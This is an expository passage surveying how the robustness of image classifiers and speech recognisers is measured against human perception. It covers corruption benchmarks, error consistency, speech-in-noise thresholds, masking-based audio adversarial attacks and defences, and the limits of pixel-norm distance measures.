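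Hu and colleagues also compared their ranges with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted photographs. ImageNet-C covers only part of the range people tolerate for noise, blur and frost, but it exceeds that range for brightness. A score on ImageNet-C therefore leaves out some changes that shouldn't matter and includes some that people can't cope with.

### Sixteen categories and a continuous scale

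Two years later, several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They tested 14 corruptions with 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories instead of two. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

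They also dropped the single threshold. For people and for each of 21 networks, they plotted accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole range. Two further numbers compare a model with people:

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under people's curve)

superiority = (area by which the model leads people) / (area under the model's curve)

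A human-relative score of 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every level of corruption. A superiority score above 0 means it is better than people at one or more levels. The two scores are separate because a model can do worse than people in light noise and better in heavy noise, and a single average would hide this.

A standard ResNet-50 tested on median blur, which removes fine detail, had an average accuracy of 0.532 over the whole range of blur, a human-relative score of 0.635 and a superiority score of 0. Since the model never did better than people, its human-relative score is its average accuracy divided by theirs. People's average accuracy must therefore have been about 0.532 / 0.635 = 0.84.

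No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the largest gaps were for blur. Three networks were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise once the visual change passed 0.85, where people were starting to have trouble recognizing the object. The same three matched or exceeded people's consistency under that noise, but that comparison favors the networks. A network always gives the same answer to the same picture, whereas the human figure again compares different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clean photograph.

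Shen and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of human experiments. People's curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were their curves for five kinds of blur. If one experiment can represent each group, the 14 corruptions need only seven experiments. Testing whether people can tell two corruptions apart took about five minutes, while a full experiment took more than five and a half hours. This saves work on new corruptions but not on new tasks. Networks still need a separate test for every corruption, since most of them coped better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, while people showed no measurable difference between the two.

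The researchers then trained the ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 corrupted pictures. Its average accuracy on median blur rose from 0.532 to 0.694, and its human-relative score rose from 0.635 to 0.828. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt the value of such gains.

### Training on the distortion in the test

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared people with three leading networks on 12 kinds of distorted picture in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They devised the 16-category task that Shen and colleagues later borrowed, and collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory. People and networks did about equally well when the colours changed, but people did better on the other distortions, often by a wide margin. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

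The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, but it often improved little on the others and sometimes got worse.

The clearest example of this involves two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on every distortion in the set, including one of these kinds of noise but not the other. Its accuracy on the missing noise was between 11% and 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

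People can cope with distortions they have never met, which is a problem for anyone who tries to meet the human-tolerance definition by training a network on a list of corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of someone at a carnival who easily recognises things through a shower of confetti, despite never having been in one before. A network trained on the corruptions in a test can score higher than people on that test without being able to handle new ones.

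### Which pictures people and models get wrong

By 2021 the gap in accuracy between people and models had largely closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with noise or blur, and recorded 85,120 human answers. The best models beat people on most of the sets, at least when people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The size of the training set mattered most. A model called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin on average.

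Equal accuracy can hide very different mistakes, so the researchers also measured error consistency, following *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two observers agree on a picture, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

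The error consistency between a person and a model is 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. They agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose the person gets 70 of 100 pictures right and the model gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If they are actually both right on 62 pictures and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.74, and the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

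In this example the person is right and the model wrong on 70 − 62 = 8 pictures. Although the model is more accurate overall, each of those eight pictures violates the correctness version if that person sets the standard. To satisfy it, the model would have to be right on all 70 pictures the person got right and on ten more, which would raise error consistency to about 0.74. So a model can be more accurate than people on a set of altered pictures and still get some wrong that people get right.

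Geirhos and colleagues found that models had overtaken people in accuracy on 12 of the 17 sets, but the models' mistakes on those sets remained unlike people's, and those of more robust models were no more similar. People were still more accurate on the other five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another), where more accurate models made mistakes more like people's. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, had the highest error consistency with people overall, but it was still well below the consistency between two people.

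That level of agreement between people is a human agreement ceiling, and no one should expect a model to exceed it by much. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the results with confidence intervals. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. But the models' intervals overlapped, so their ranking is unreliable.

Error consistency is also looser than the matching version, because it counts two observers as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one answers "cat" and the other "truck".

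### Newer models and unfamiliar distortions

Models may have made the progress that Geirhos and colleagues reported because web-scale training sets contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. They designed six distortions that rarely occur online, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures and another that cuts it into bent vertical strips.

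Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and gave 11,400 answers in total. The models' results varied far more than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best people.

That is a stronger result than the one from 2021, because exposure during training is a much less likely explanation. It still doesn't show that these models meet the human-tolerance definition. Li and colleagues included distortions that challenge human perception and set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than guessing. A model can raise its average accuracy by recognizing images that people can't, but those successes don't count under the correctness version.

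Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, deal with this by sorting distortions according to how much they hurt people. They went back to the 2021 human data and scored each condition, meaning one distortion at one strength:

difficulty score = (people's average log-odds of a right answer on distorted pictures − the same average on undistorted pictures) / (spread between people on undistorted pictures).

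Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Because the score comes directly from people's answers, it avoids a problem with the visual-change score, on which an image scoring 0.48 could be harder for people than one scoring 0.98. A score of −2 means the same drop in human performance for any distortion.

People's accuracy differed significantly from normal in 58 of the 65 conditions. Only the other seven could fall within the human-tolerated range, and perhaps not all of them do, since testing four people per condition might miss a small drop. Most of the 2021 comparison therefore concerns pictures that people already find hard. Hu and colleagues' requirements don't apply to such pictures, though the correctness version still applies to the ones that people get right.

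Xu and colleagues divided the conditions into four groups by difficulty. In the easiest group, which includes the undistorted pictures, models typically exceeded human accuracy. In the hardest, people were guessing, so their mistakes are a poor standard for anyone. In between, vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, made the most human-like mistakes overall. When people and models both got a mildly distorted picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong label as people almost as often as other people did. But no model approached the human ceiling on the whole. (The paper contradicts itself about which of two older designs is closer to people under mild distortion: the abstract names convolutional networks and the introduction names vision transformers.)

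*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the weakest image distortion that people and multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, can detect. On a scale up to 50, people noticed noise at level 2.24, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the better open models tested, needed 12.83. For changes in contrast, the levels were 3.42 and 29.42. The people were watching for flicker in the image, which may have made small differences easier to spot.

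In *DistortBench* (2026), 18 vision-language models had to name the distortion in a picture. The best model got 61.9% right, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% (plus or minus about six points) for a majority vote of people.

A model that fails to detect noise isn't necessarily robust to it, because the noise may still change the label the model gives. A robust model doesn't need to detect noise if its only task is to name the object, but it does if it is asked whether a photograph has been altered.

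## Measuring what listeners tolerate in speech

Hearing researchers have been distorting recordings of speech since the 1950s to find out how much distortion listeners can tolerate. Their data can be used to hold speech recognisers to a human standard. But a typical experiment measures how understanding declines, while the judgement and correctness versions require data on where the decline begins and which words listeners still understand.

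### Words understood in noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of speech / power of noise).

At 0 dB the two have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. In a typical experiment, listeners hear sentences at several SNRs and repeat what they heard, and the researcher counts the words they got right. The share of words understood usually follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

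p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − s₅₀))),

where s is the SNR, k sets how steep the curve is, and s₅₀ is the level at which the listener understands half the words. Audiologists call that level the speech reception threshold.

Suppose a listener's threshold is −6 dB, a recogniser's is 0 dB, and k is 0.5 for both. (These numbers are invented, but people with normal hearing do usually follow half of a simple sentence when steady noise is a few decibels stronger than the speech.)

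| SNR | Listener: words right | Recogniser: words right |
|---|---|---|
| −12 dB | 5% | 0.2% |
| −6 dB | 50% | 5% |
| 0 dB | 95% | 50% |
| 6 dB | 99.8% | 95% |
| 12 dB | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

In a quiet room, at 12 dB, nobody would notice a difference between the listener and the recogniser. At 0 dB the listener misses one word in twenty and the recogniser misses one in two. The gap in percentage points depends on the noise level, but the gap in decibels is always 6 dB, so the recogniser needs noise about a quarter as strong to do as well as the listener.

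Researchers like the halfway level because the curve is steepest there, so a few sentences are enough to locate it. But a listener at that level has already lost half the words, which puts it past the edge of the range humans tolerate. The edge in this example is somewhere above 0 dB, where the curve is so flat that detecting a drop takes many more sentences.

As with pictures, matching people's accuracy isn't enough to satisfy the correctness version. At −6 dB, a recogniser with the same accuracy curve as the listener could correctly recognise only the words the listener misses.

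One also has to score people and machines in the same way. If a recogniser returns all ten words of a sentence and adds three that nobody said, it gets 100% of the words right but has a word error rate of 30%. With enough added words, the error rate can exceed 100%. The test material also matters, because people can use context to fill in missing sounds in a sentence but not in an isolated word.

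### Speech reversed, stretched and interrupted

Noise is only one way to damage speech. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) ran a series of classic listening experiments on four speech recognisers: DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Fairseq-S2T and Silero. All four were trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and got about 80% of the words right on undamaged test recordings.

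Most of the manipulations cut the sound into short windows and change each one. Adolfi and colleagues varied the window length from a fraction of a millisecond to more than a second, so that a human-like pattern could appear even at settings no listening experiment had used. They checked whether the machines' curves had the same shape as published human ones. Because they tested no new listeners, their results compare the pattern of errors but don't show whether humans or machines made fewer.

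| Manipulation | What it does to the sound | People | The four recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Puts the samples in each window in random order | Understanding falls quickly as windows lengthen | Same pattern, with nothing recognisable from about 2 ms |
| Reversal | Plays each window backwards | Perfect at 5 to 50 ms, partial above 100 ms | Close match |
| Time warping | Speeds speech up or slows it down at the same pitch | Cope less and less up to a factor of 3 or 4, and worse with fast speech | Same pattern |
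| Mosaic | Averages blocks of time and frequency, like a pixelated picture | Do better than with reversal | Same advantage |
| Chimaera | Combines the loudness pattern of speech with the fine detail of noise, or the reverse | Depends on which part carries the speech and on the number of frequency bands | Same pattern |
| Interruption | Replaces part of each window with silence, or covers it with noise | Good at many window lengths, with a dip at fairly short ones | Differ from each other, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
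| Repackaging | Squeezes each window and adds silence after it | Recover when the silence restores the original timing | No recovery |

Listeners notice all these changes because the speech sounds unnatural, so the experiments bear on the judgement and correctness versions but not the indistinguishability version. Nobody had trained the recognisers on backwards or pixelated speech, so it is impressive that they handle so much of it at roughly the same settings as people do.

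Adolfi and colleagues point out that the curves may reflect where speech carries its information. If a manipulation destroys that information at a certain window length, any competent system will fail there, however it works, so similar curves don't show that the systems work as people do.

Repackaging shows the clearest difference between people and the recognisers. The method divides a recording into windows of, for example, 250 ms and compresses each to 125 ms without changing the pitch. This halves the sentence's length and makes it harder to follow. Adding 125 ms of silence after each compressed window restores the original length, and people then understand the sentence much better, although no speech has been added. With longer silences they get worse again, so their error rate forms a U as the amount of silence increases. Adolfi and colleagues tried many compression rates and window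 lengths, but all four recognisers got worse as silence increased, with no recovery.

That is a failure under the correctness version, because people recover words that the systems miss. It also makes it harder to justify a single limit on what people tolerate, like those Hu and colleagues set for pictures. With repackaged speech, adding more and more silence to fast speech first helps listeners, then hurts them. With interrupted speech, performance dips and recovers as the windows change length. So the changes people tolerate need not form a single interval, and one threshold may leave some of them out.

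The human recovery has several possible explanations. The pauses may restore the spacing of the acoustic landmarks that listeners use to divide up speech, or they may bring the bursts back into step with rhythms in the brain. Alternatively, people may process speech over two time spans at once, roughly 25 to 50 ms and 150 to 250 ms, and rely on the longer one when the shorter one is damaged. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the recognisers lack such mechanisms, and that a different training regime or a bigger model would not supply them.

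Four recognisers trained on audiobooks can't establish that. All four learnt from people reading aloud at normal speed, and later systems have learnt from far more varied sound. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that training on the manipulated recordings might help close some gaps in performance. But such training may not carry over to other distortions, as Geirhos and colleagues found with pictures. Adolfi and colleagues' pessimism has some independent support on noise. They cite a 2021 comparison in which Weerts, Rosen and others gave three recognisers a battery of hearing tests and also found difficulties that people don't have.

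### A benchmark without listeners

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests, with 114 scenarios. Some use real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, with the meetings and parties recorded by microphones both near the speaker and across the room. Others add background noise, echo, filters, special effects or adversarial perturbations to clean recordings of audiobooks and talks, and some use computer-generated voices. Shah and colleagues include special effects and adversarial perturbations partly because people are usually robust to them, "and thus ASR [automatic speech recognition] models are expected to be as well".

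They measure robustness by the rise in word error rate from clean speech to the changed speech. For everything except attacks, they then adjust for difficulty:

normalised rise = 100 × (rise in word error rate) / (difficulty score).

The score averages about 50, and a higher score means worse sound. The error rate of Canary, a recogniser from Nvidia, was 205 percentage points higher on accented Spanish than on clean Spanish. Accented Spanish had a difficulty score of 29.3, so the normalised rise was about 700. The rise could be this large because Canary's transcripts contained more errors than there were words to recognise.

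In the English results below, the first column of figures is an ordinary word error rate, the middle columns are normalised rises, and the last is an unadjusted rise in percentage points.

| Recogniser | Clean speech | Background noise | Room acoustics | Accents | Distant microphone | Average without attacks | Attack on each recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
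| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

All these systems came out before 2025. Whisper's 3.1 for background noise means at most about three extra errors per hundred words, which leaves little room for people to do better. Every system does much worse with distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties. A version of wav2vec 2.0 had the most human-like curves in Adolfi and colleagues' interruption tests, but wav2vec 2.0 does worst here on everything except attacks, so a system can evidently fail in a human-like pattern and still fail much more often.

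The ranking also depends on the test. Canary led a public leaderboard of recognisers on which Whisper large-v2 came tenth, but Shah and colleagues found Whisper more robust. Canary had particular trouble with echo and changes of speed and pitch. Larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data seemed to matter little. In vision, Geirhos and colleagues had found that training set size mattered most. Neither result comes from a controlled experiment, since the models differ in many ways at once.

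The ranking of systems nearly reverses when an attacker tailors added sound to each recording, and the systems that cope best with noise and accents do worst. The added sound has between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech. The difference between average and worst-case robustness matters as much for speech as for pictures.

Shah and colleagues take their difficulty score from two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, which predict how people would rate the quality of a sound. They didn't measure how well people understand the recordings, and speech can sound bad but still be easy to understand. The programs' scores also conflict. For speech played a quarter faster at the same pitch, DNSMOS gives a low difficulty of 25.7, while PESQ gives 79.0, close to the 81.0 it gives for speech under the loudest noise from one of the benchmark's noise collections. Any listener would find the faster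 speech much easier than the noisy speech. When the benchmark divides by such a score, it discounts errors that people wouldn't make, which is the opposite of what the human-tolerance definition requires.

A listening test could replace the predicted scores. It would also show how hard the noise conditions are, which is unclear because the main text gives SNRs of 10 to 40 dB and the appendix gives 0 to 30 dB. Listeners with normal hearing would probably understand nearly everything over most of either range, so most of the recognisers' extra errors in noise would count as failures of robustness.

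### Sounds that other sounds hide

The indistinguishability version concerns changes that people can't hear at all, so it requires a different kind of measurement. Whether someone can hear a faint sound depends on what else is playing. In silence, each frequency has its own threshold, and very low or very high notes need much more energy to be heard than notes in the middle of the hearing range. A loud tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold for frequencies near it, so a quieter tone that was audible by itself becomes inaudible. This effect, called auditory masking, lasts for up to a few hundred milliseconds after the loud sound stops, because the ear needs time to recover. There is also a smaller effect just before the loud sound starts. Music compression formats use masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners won't hear.

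Masking offers a better limit for attack research than a cap on volume, which allows the same small change everywhere. A researcher can estimate the masking threshold at each moment and frequency and keep the added sound below it. This permits larger changes in loud passages.

People can still hear many of these attacks. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports a listening test in which people compared clean recordings with attacks meant to survive being played aloud in a room. They judged the two different 95% of the time when the attack ignored masking and 71% of the time when it used masking. They picked out the original 97% of the time without masking and 89% with it. When they compared the two kinds of attack directly, they judged the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But most of these attacks fall outside the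 indistinguishability version of the definition, because listeners could tell that something had changed.

### Removing what people cannot hear

The same knowledge can be used to defend a recogniser. If the recogniser never receives the sounds that people can't hear, an attacker can't hide anything in them. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built such a recogniser from Kaldi, a widely used speech toolkit. They regard attacks as inevitable, so they aim to make any successful attack audible rather than to prevent attacks altogether.

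Their filter divides a recording into short time frames n and frequencies k, estimates the human hearing threshold H(n, k) with a standard model of masking, and keeps a component of strength S(n, k) only if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ.

With Φ at 0 dB, the filter removes what the model predicts people can't hear. At 12 dB, it also removes sound up to 12 dB above the threshold, which people can hear. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where there is little speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser on filtered recordings, so it learnt to recognise speech without the missing sound.

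The first experiment tested whether an ordinary recogniser, Kaldi, uses inaudible sound. Its word error rate was 5.90% on normal recordings and 8.74%, almost 50% more errors, on recordings from which the masking filter (at 0 dB) had removed the inaudible parts. If the hearing model is right, the two sets sound the same to people, so Kaldi fails the indistinguishability version of the definition even without an attacker. Dompteur's error rate hardly changed, from 6.33% on normal recordings to 6.10% on filtered ones.

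Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked 50 recordings, each time trying to make the recogniser output one particular sentence. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the defence and could add as much sound as necessary. They measured the noise with an SNR averaged over 16 ms segments, so lower figures mean a noisier attack.

| System | Word error rate without attack | Successful attacks | Average SNR of successful attacks |
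|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main result is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, where only two attacks succeeded, so it is based on two recordings. The 6 dB comparison is based on many more recordings and shows an increase of about 13 dB, or roughly twenty times the noise energy.

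At 0 dB, where the filter removes only what people supposedly can't hear, every attack succeeded with about 5 dB more noise than before. Most of the protection therefore comes from discarding sound that people *can* hear. That makes Dompteur a less pure example of copying human hearing than its description suggests, and it costs accuracy. Compared with unmodified Kaldi, the error rate is about 1.5 percentage points higher at 12 dB and 1.9 points higher at 14 dB. The cost at 0 dB is only 0.2 points. (The frequency filter alone actually improved the error rate slightly, to 5.55%.)

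To find out whether people notice the attacks, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 listeners online. Each listener rated the sound quality of six sets of clips, based on speech, music and birdsong, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each set contained the original, a hidden attack on unmodified Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately worse version to anchor the low end of the scale. The version played explained about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the differences between versions held up across ages and for both headphones and loudspeakers. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people can easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings.

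The 77% figure is generous because the comparison includes the untouched original and the anchor, which were bound to get very different ratings. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't tell those two apart. Because the test used only recordings on which all four attacks had worked, the two speech sets were presumably the only two on which the attacks succeeded at 12 dB. Still, listeners would almost certainly notice attacks with several times more noise energy than speech energy.

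An audible attack can still fool the recogniser. A listener who hears "play the Beatles" under heavy noise still reports those words, while the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence. So Dompteur mainly addresses the indistinguishability version, and a successful attack on it still breaks the judgement version. Eisenhofer and colleagues hope eventually to force attackers to distort the audio so much that a listener would hear the attacker's words too, and the recogniser and the listener would then agree. Whether people can already detect words in seemingly meaningless adversarial sound is a separate experimental question, whose answer depends on the listener and what they expect to hear.

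### Decibels and listeners' judgements

Many attack papers don't test listeners at all. They report how loud the added sound is compared with the recording, usually as

20 × log₁₀(largest value in the added sound / largest value in the recording).

By convention, a sound added to a recording (a perturbation) is acceptable if it is below −32 dB, which means that its highest peak is at most about 2.5% of the recording's. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested this convention on one-second recordings of commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". For each command, they made perturbations that could fool a recogniser on many recordings of it. For every command, roughly 90% or more of the altered recordings met the −32 dB limit.

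Eighteen people then listened to clean and perturbed clips. They identified the words correctly in nearly all of them. By the paper's counts, they misidentified 9 of 110 clean clips and 4 of 106 perturbed ones. But they rated only 33% of the perturbed clips as free of obvious artificial noise, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones.

In another test, each person heard a clean clip and its perturbed version, then heard one of the two again and had to say which it was. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

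| Loudness of the original recording | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| High | 55.6% |

The perturbations preserved people's judgement at every loudness but could have been undetectable only in the loud recordings. Even there the evidence is weak, since 36 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 72%. A recogniser that failed on the quieter recordings violated the judgement version of the definition but not the indistinguishability version, although the usual measure would have classed most of the changes as acceptably faint.

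The measure fails because it compares two peaks without accounting for when they occur. Suppose a spoken "stop" peaks at 1,000 units and the added sound never exceeds 20. That gives −34 dB, which passes. But in the half-second before the word, the recording may contain only a hiss averaging 5 units, and an added sound that also averages 5 units would be as loud as the hiss. Nothing masks the added sound until the word begins.

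Vadillo and Santana therefore measure the spoken part and the background separately, and use average strength as well as peaks. By these measures, most of their perturbations exceeded −32 dB in the background, and about half exceeded −20 dB. One of the sound samples for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* gets −35 dB on the usual measure and −8 dB on theirs.

Their experiment was small, and they deliberately chose a hard kind of attack, perturbations that have to work on many recordings. These need to be louder than perturbations made for a single recording. In early trials, the researchers found the single-recording kind plainly inaudible. However, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) repeated the study with a larger group of 36 listeners and again found the conventional measures unreliable.

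A better formula for spoken commands may not work for other sounds, since a song has no silent half-second in which added noise stands out. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, a 2025 study, had volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips, with at least five ratings per pair, to compare existing measures with human judgements and train a new one. In the University of the Basque Country's *How to fool audio models for AI*, Vadillo says that the general problem "remains open" and that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

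## Distance measures as substitutes for human judgement

A decibel limit on added sound is one of many formulas that substitute for human judgement. Researchers need such formulas mainly to train robust systems. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. If an adversarial training program takes ten steps to find a harmful change to each picture, and goes through the set 100 times, it must check 50 million changed pictures against its limit. Shen and colleagues' large experiment on people produced only about 120,000 answers. People also can't supply the slope that the search follows, because they can't tell how much more noticeable a change becomes when one pixel gets very slightly brighter.

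Researchers want a distance d(x, x′) that a machine can compute quickly, with a limit ε such that people tolerate a change exactly when d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A formula can fail by allowing changes that people notice or that alter their answer, or by ruling out changes that people would never spot.

### Pixel norms and what people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* whether any pixel norm matches the point at which people notice a change. They surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used norms because other papers did. A fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

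The norms in question form a family. For a list of changes d₁, d₂ and so on,

‖d‖ₚ = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

The p-norm of a change to a picture is the total change when p = 1 and the Euclidean norm when p = 2, and it approaches the maximum norm as p grows. Sen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a single value of p works for every picture. The threshold may differ between pictures, but people must miss every change whose norm is below it and notice every other change.

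Sen and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could go back to at any time. The study used ten kinds of change for each photograph. Eight were simple, such as altering scattered dots, a central rectangle or the whole picture, and two were attacks computed against the Inception V3 classifier. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all four attention checks.

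If the hypothesis were true, all the just noticeable changes to a photograph would have about the same norm. They didn't.

| Norm | Photograph | One change, median size when noticed | Another change, median size when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (p = 1) | Panda | Attack on the whole picture: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | Macaw | Every colour value altered equally: 4,402 | Attack on the whole picture: 1,049 |
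| Maximum | Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

The panda photograph had 268,203 colour values, so its total of 1,068,581 is about 4 steps per value, which is the standard limit on ImageNet. That limit is supposed to keep the static invisible, but the typical participant could just about see it, at least on this photograph and when they could switch to the original with one key press.

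These comparisons rule out three values of p, but some other value might still work. To rule out all of them, Sen and colleagues compared two changes to the cat that each altered 288 red values by the same amount, a. The norm of such a change is a × 288^(1/p), so for any p the two changes have equal norms when a is equal. If a norm matched human perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. People needed a median of 62 steps to notice the change when the 288 values were scattered at random, but only 37 when the values lay around the cat's eyes. People look at eyes, but a norm does not depend on where in the picture a change falls.

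Three alternatives failed the same kind of test. Sen and colleagues tried the earth mover's distance (the amount of shifting needed to turn one picture's distribution of colour values into the other's), structural similarity (which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns) and the distance between the two pictures in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw picture, changes that were just noticeable had a median Inception V3 distance of 1.8 when they were scattered red dots and 13.6 when they came from an attack. The attack was designed to disturb Inception V3, so it unsurprisingly affected that network's features far more than it affected people's perception. Any distance that relies on a network has this weakness to some degree.

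Of the measures tested, the pixel norm with p = 3 came closest to matching human judgement. It varied least across the pictures whose changes were just noticeable, though it still varied a lot. The ranking is based on ten kinds of change and three photographs, and a different selection could easily rank another p first. The case against norms in general is much stronger, because one clear mismatch is enough to refute the hypothesis that a norm matches human judgement.

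Sen and colleagues asked only what people notice, so their results apply to the version of the definition based on indistinguishability. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had studied people's labels a year earlier, in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). They found that people may put two altered thumbnails in different categories even when both are the same Lp distance from the original.

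### A shifted 3 and a 3 with two more strokes

A small example shows how poorly a norm can substitute for human judgement of a change. On a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a 3 is drawn like the one on a pocket calculator, with three horizontal bars joined by a vertical line down the right side. The digit is 21 rows tall and its lines are one pixel thick, so each of its rows contains one unbroken run of white.

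Moving the digit one pixel to the right changes 42 pixels by 1, because in every row the pixel at the left end of the run goes dark and the pixel just past the right end lights up. Drawing a vertical line down the left side of the original digit makes it an 8 but changes only 18 pixels, because three of the line's 21 pixels are already white where the bars end.

| Change | Total change | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | What people see |
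|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 42 | 6.5 | 1 | The same 3 |
| Two white strokes on the left | 18 | 4.2 | 1 | An 8 |
| The same strokes at 60% brightness | 10.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Probably still an 8 |

Few people would spot the shift unless they flicked back and forth between the two pictures, yet measured by the norms, it is at least as large as the change that turns one digit into another.

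Suppose an engineer wants a classifier to withstand the shift and sets a Euclidean limit of 6.5. To meet this requirement at the original picture, the classifier has to label everything within 6.5 of it "3", including the 8. The requirement itself has therefore produced excessive invariance. The limit has to be below 4.2 for the classifier to be free to label the 8 correctly (or below 2.5, to be safe about grey strokes), and the requirement then no longer covers the shift.

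The same reasoning applies to any picture and any norm. If r is the size of the smallest change that gives the picture a new human label, a classifier that labels the original correctly and keeps that label at distances of r and beyond must mislabel the changed picture. Increasing robustness under the norm past r therefore increases error as judged by people.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that real models have this problem. They made small changes that altered the class human labellers saw but not the answer robust models gave. Some of the models came with a valid proof that no change of that size could flip their answer, so they were certain to get the changed examples wrong. Defending a model against ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not people's,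 made it worse on the kind made here.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trace this to features of standard datasets that predict the label and are more robust than they should be. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, a typical 3 and a typical 8 differ in far more than 18 pixels, since different people wrote them. A model can therefore ignore any two small strokes and still label nearly all the test digits correctly. Such a model can have high accuracy and an impressive certified limit, but it may still label a 3 as a 3 after someone has turned it into an 8.

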